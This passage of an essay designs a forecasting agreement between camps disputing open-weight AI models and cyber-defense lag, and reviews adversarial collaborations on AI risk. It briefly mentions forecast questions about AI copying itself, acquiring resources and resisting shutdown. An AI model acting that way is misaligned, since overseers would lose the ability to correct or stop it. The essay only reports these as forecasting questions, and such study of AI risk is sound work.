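The margin suits such an agreement because it depends on only two dates, when the fix arrives and when the open-weight model arrives. The buffer and the countermeasure time start on the same date, so that date cancels out. The margin is the number of months by which the fix arrives before the model, and it is negative if the model arrives first.

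In this invented agreement, the Halt side wants to keep dangerous models from spreading. Whether to stop AI development is a separate question.

| Term | What the two sides sign |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 2028 to 2030, a ransomware crew with $50,000 and the best open-weight model will usually be able to exploit newly found serious flaws before half of the affected internet-facing machines have a fix |
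| Forecasts | Halt side 80%, Diffusion side 20% |
| Start | A closed model passes a new network exercise, harder than any that AISI has used so far |
| Sample | The model searches widely used programs, and the arbiter draws 200 of the serious flaws at random |
| Attackers' date | An open-weight model passes the same exercise under the same conditions |
| Defenders' date | At least 100 of the 200 flaws have a fix on half of the machines they affect |
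| Data | AISI tests the models, Censys scans for fixes, and independent researchers check a sample of machines |
| Judge | A statistician whom both sides accept |
| Deadline | June 30, 2028 |

The two sides then agree on how to read the margin:

| Margin | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Halt side moves to | Diffusion side moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
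| −2 months or worse | 60% | 20% | 3 | 92% | 43% |
| Between −2 and +2 months | 30% | 30% | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| +2 months or better | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 44% | 5% |

A margin of −2 months or worse counts against the Diffusion side, which would support a rule that developers keep the weights of such models private for six months. A margin of +2 months or better counts against the Halt side, which would stop asking for an indefinite ban on publishing the weights and accept a three-month delay. If the result falls in between, neither side changes its policy, and they repeat the trial with the next model that qualifies.

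The middle band exists because the choice of pass mark alone can change the measured lag by a few months. It also lets the arbiter announce the result two months after the first of the two dates. If the open-weight model arrives first and half of the machines still lack fixes two months later, the margin is already −2 or worse, however long the remaining repairs take.

The agreement sets the target at half of the machines patched because a stricter target would make the test less informative. More than 70% of PHP installations may never receive a patch for PHP2Shell. With a 90% target, a bad margin might be almost certain whether or not the claim was true, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. A Halt advocate could fairly object that the unpatched half would still give criminals plenty of victims. Censys could also publish the date when 90% of machines are patched, but it would not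 affect the agreed result.

The arbiter should also check that the forecasts are consistent. Given the chances in the table, the Halt side must put the probability of a bad margin at 52% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%), and the Diffusion side must put it at 28%. The Halt side's three possible later forecasts, weighted by their chances, average 80%, the same as its forecast today. If they averaged 60%, the Halt side would already expect the evidence to lower its forecast and should lower it now.

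If a government blocked the open-weight model in the meantime, the ban could make the margin positive even if defenders had worked slowly. The agreement should therefore declare the trial void if this happens, or if neither date has arrived by the deadline.

Even this agreement would leave the sides far apart. If we average the two sides' forecasts to get the chances of the three results, the expected gap shrinks by about a sixth, from 60 points to about 50.

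### What such exercises have achieved

A real exercise on a broader question, whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, closed less of the gap. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran it for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023 and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They brought together 11 people who worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

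Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. They debated online and held video calls, most with a moderator, in which each had to summarize the other's views. They and the organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For the most promising, most of which would be resolved by 2030, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

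The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of that small movement had other causes, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts cited policymakers' and the public's growing attention to AI risk. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement.

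The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues work through its effect on the pair of opponents in the middle of their ranking:

| | Worried participant | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
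| Now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 19.4% | 0.20% | 19.2 |

The pair's combined forecast gives "yes" a 22% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the expected gap shrinks by about 5%, to 21.5 points. A weighted average of the rounded figures gives 21.7. The pair would end up closer only if the answer was no. If it was yes, both would become more worried, but the worried participant would move much further.

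Each group's best crux before 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The skeptics trusted superforecasters, and the worried group trusted well-known alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend. A question about cyberattacks was nearly useless, because the worried group's median forecast was 21% whether or not the attacks happened, and the skeptics' median barely changed.

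An agreement about the margin might do better because it concerns a nearer and less extreme event. Someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%, so no test can be expected to move that person far. Someone who starts at 20% has much more room to move. The institute's chief executive also wrote, in a comment on *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, that superforecasters and specialists have so far been relatively aligned on the risks AI poses in biology and computer security. But those groups are not the two camps, which could still disagree widely over open-weight models.

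In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by people with opposing views of AI's future. Three *AI 2027* authors, including Lifland, signed it with Kapoor and Narayanan. Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The statement grew out of the July 2025 CSET workshop, where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

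They did find 11 points of agreement. They all supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more government expertise in AI, and thought that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. They also agreed that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can learn to use it against cyberattacks. People who disagree about what AI will become can therefore still agree on useful policies.

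The two camps make similar forecasts, so it is difficult to test quickly between their views. If both views give a result the same probability, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it cannot favor either. The signatories of the joint statement all thought that AI might outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they disagreed about what that would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the benchmarks a poor guide to real work, while *AI 2027* treats some of them as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research. The signatories promised to work together on measures that would distinguish the two futures.

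The follow-ups in 2026 have done more to collect evidence than to establish in advance how to interpret it. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues) introduced CRUX, a project by 17 researchers with a range of expectations about AI. None of them co-wrote *AI 2027*. In the project's first test, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. It made two mistakes, one of which a person had to correct. The team planned to test agents on AI research later, and *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reported a failure in July.

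CRUX should help with disputes about what AI can do now, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider more urgent than prediction. But after each test, a camp can still decide that it had expected the outcome all along.

Public forecasts make that harder. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that staff members Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both signed the joint statement, came 16th and 41st of 413 in a forecasting survey about 2025. The staff did especially well on Cybench, where AI improved faster than forecasters as a group had expected. But Larsen and Kokotajlo overestimated progress on a test of AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* later judged that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

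Some of the scenario's authors have also changed their forecasts in public. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, shows that three of them pushed back their dates for a superhuman AI programmer during 2025, and that two moved theirs earlier again in the first months of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute now tracks changes of mind across a whole panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeats a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. These records show whether people update, but not whether they move as far as they would have promised beforehand.

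Experience in other fields gives reason for modest hopes. Isch and colleagues received survey responses from 29 scholars in 13 joint projects between scientific opponents. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favored the opponent's view more than their own. Still, 27 of the 29 were willing to do it again, and most thought the joint work was better than their other research. The survey probably missed the worst experiences, because all the projects had finished or nearly finished.

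### What would spoil the agreement

People who know how a measure works may improve the score without improving security. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers can train AI on any task precise enough for a benchmark, and that software maintainers would reject many AI solutions that pass a leading programming test. In the margin trial, a supplier that knew which of its flaws were in the sample could fix those first. The arbiter should therefore keep the list of 200 sampled flaws secret and report all the flaws to suppliers in the same way. The arbiter could publish a digital fingerprint of the list on the first day, to prove later that nobody had changed it without revealing the flaws.

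Companies with an interest in the result will hold some of the data. The developer of the closed model could hand over only flaws that are easy to fix, or refuse to run the search after seeing early results. At least two developers should promise access before the trial starts, and an outsider should watch the search. Funding can raise similar doubts. Open Philanthropy paid for Rosenberg and colleagues' study, and its staff recommended some of the worried participants. These ties do not make the findings wrong, but a skeptic might have accepted them more readily if the two camps had split the cost and each had chosen its own team.

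The new exercise may also become too easy, since recent OpenAI models have already beaten AISI's hardest network exercise. If it did, closed and open-weight models might pass it within weeks of each other, and the buffer would look shorter than it was for more dangerous abilities. AISI should have a harder exercise ready, and the agreement should state when it would replace the first. Changing exercises after the open-weight model's result would give the losing side an excuse to reject the trial.

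People can change what a threshold means without changing the threshold itself. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that two people who forecast whether "an AI will resist being shut down" may imagine different events, one alarming and the other a technicality. Similarly, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had expert panelists predict what share of their colleagues would later choose a scenario of rapid AI progress, but reported the answer as the scenario's probability. After criticism, it corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose that scenario. To prevent such confusion, each side could give the arbiter, before the trial begins, the statements it will publish after each possible result.

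Finally, the result may come too late. Amodei proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new models, but the margin trial could take a year or more, and most of the questions in Rosenberg and colleagues' study will not have answers until 2030. The two sides could agree on an early reading, such as how many of the 200 flaws have a repair after 60 days. If a low number had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it would move the Halt side to 86% and the Diffusion side to 27%.

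The final result should then replace the early one. Slow repairs contribute to a bad margin, so multiplying the two ratios would count the same delay twice and put the Diffusion side at 53% instead of the agreed 43%.

### Who has to prove what

If the margin falls in the middle band or the trial fails, governments still have to decide whether to allow publication. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, put most of the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They accept that precaution is sometimes right but say it needs a stronger justification without clear evidence that the harm will occur. They would require an even stronger justification if a policy restricts companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

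Their historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually reversed the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. The example shows that precaution can hold back a useful technology, but not that every technology will turn out as well.

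A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that the worried side bears the burden of proof because it predicts a departure from history. That is a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but a policy also has to account for the harm a mistake would do, much as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

*AI 2027* puts the burden of proof on the other side. In a note to the joint statement, it says that handing important decisions to AI may make sense once developers have "rigorously shown" that it is safe, and that nobody is close to doing so. This standard concerns giving AI power, but a Halt advocate can apply similar reasoning to publishing a model's weights, arguing that because nobody can recall them, the publisher should first show that defenses are ready.

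The cost of each mistake affects how much proof a decision needs. Let p be the probability that offense is favored, H the harm from publishing if it is, and D the benefit lost by restricting if it is not. If the restriction works, it is worthwhile when:

p × H > (1 − p) × D

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the government should restrict when p is above 50%. The threshold falls to 20% if publishing wrongly would do four times as much harm as restricting wrongly, and rises to 80% if the reverse is true.

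This affects what each side can honestly promise. A good margin would bring the Halt side down to 44%. A Halt supporter with a threshold of 20% would still want the ban and should not promise to drop it after one such result. A second, independent result would bring that person down to 14%, so the promise should require two. The sides should write down H and D along with their forecasts, or they may discover after the trial that they disagreed about those two values all along.

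They could also shift the burden of proof after a fixed period. If the evidence is unclear, the publisher of a model that passes the exercise would keep its weights private for 90 days, then could release them without having to prove anything. Anyone who wanted a longer delay would have to produce new evidence that defenders were still behind. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments will keep demanding more control unless supporters of restriction say where they would stop. An expiry date would partly address that worry, provided officials could not renew the delay on the old evidence.
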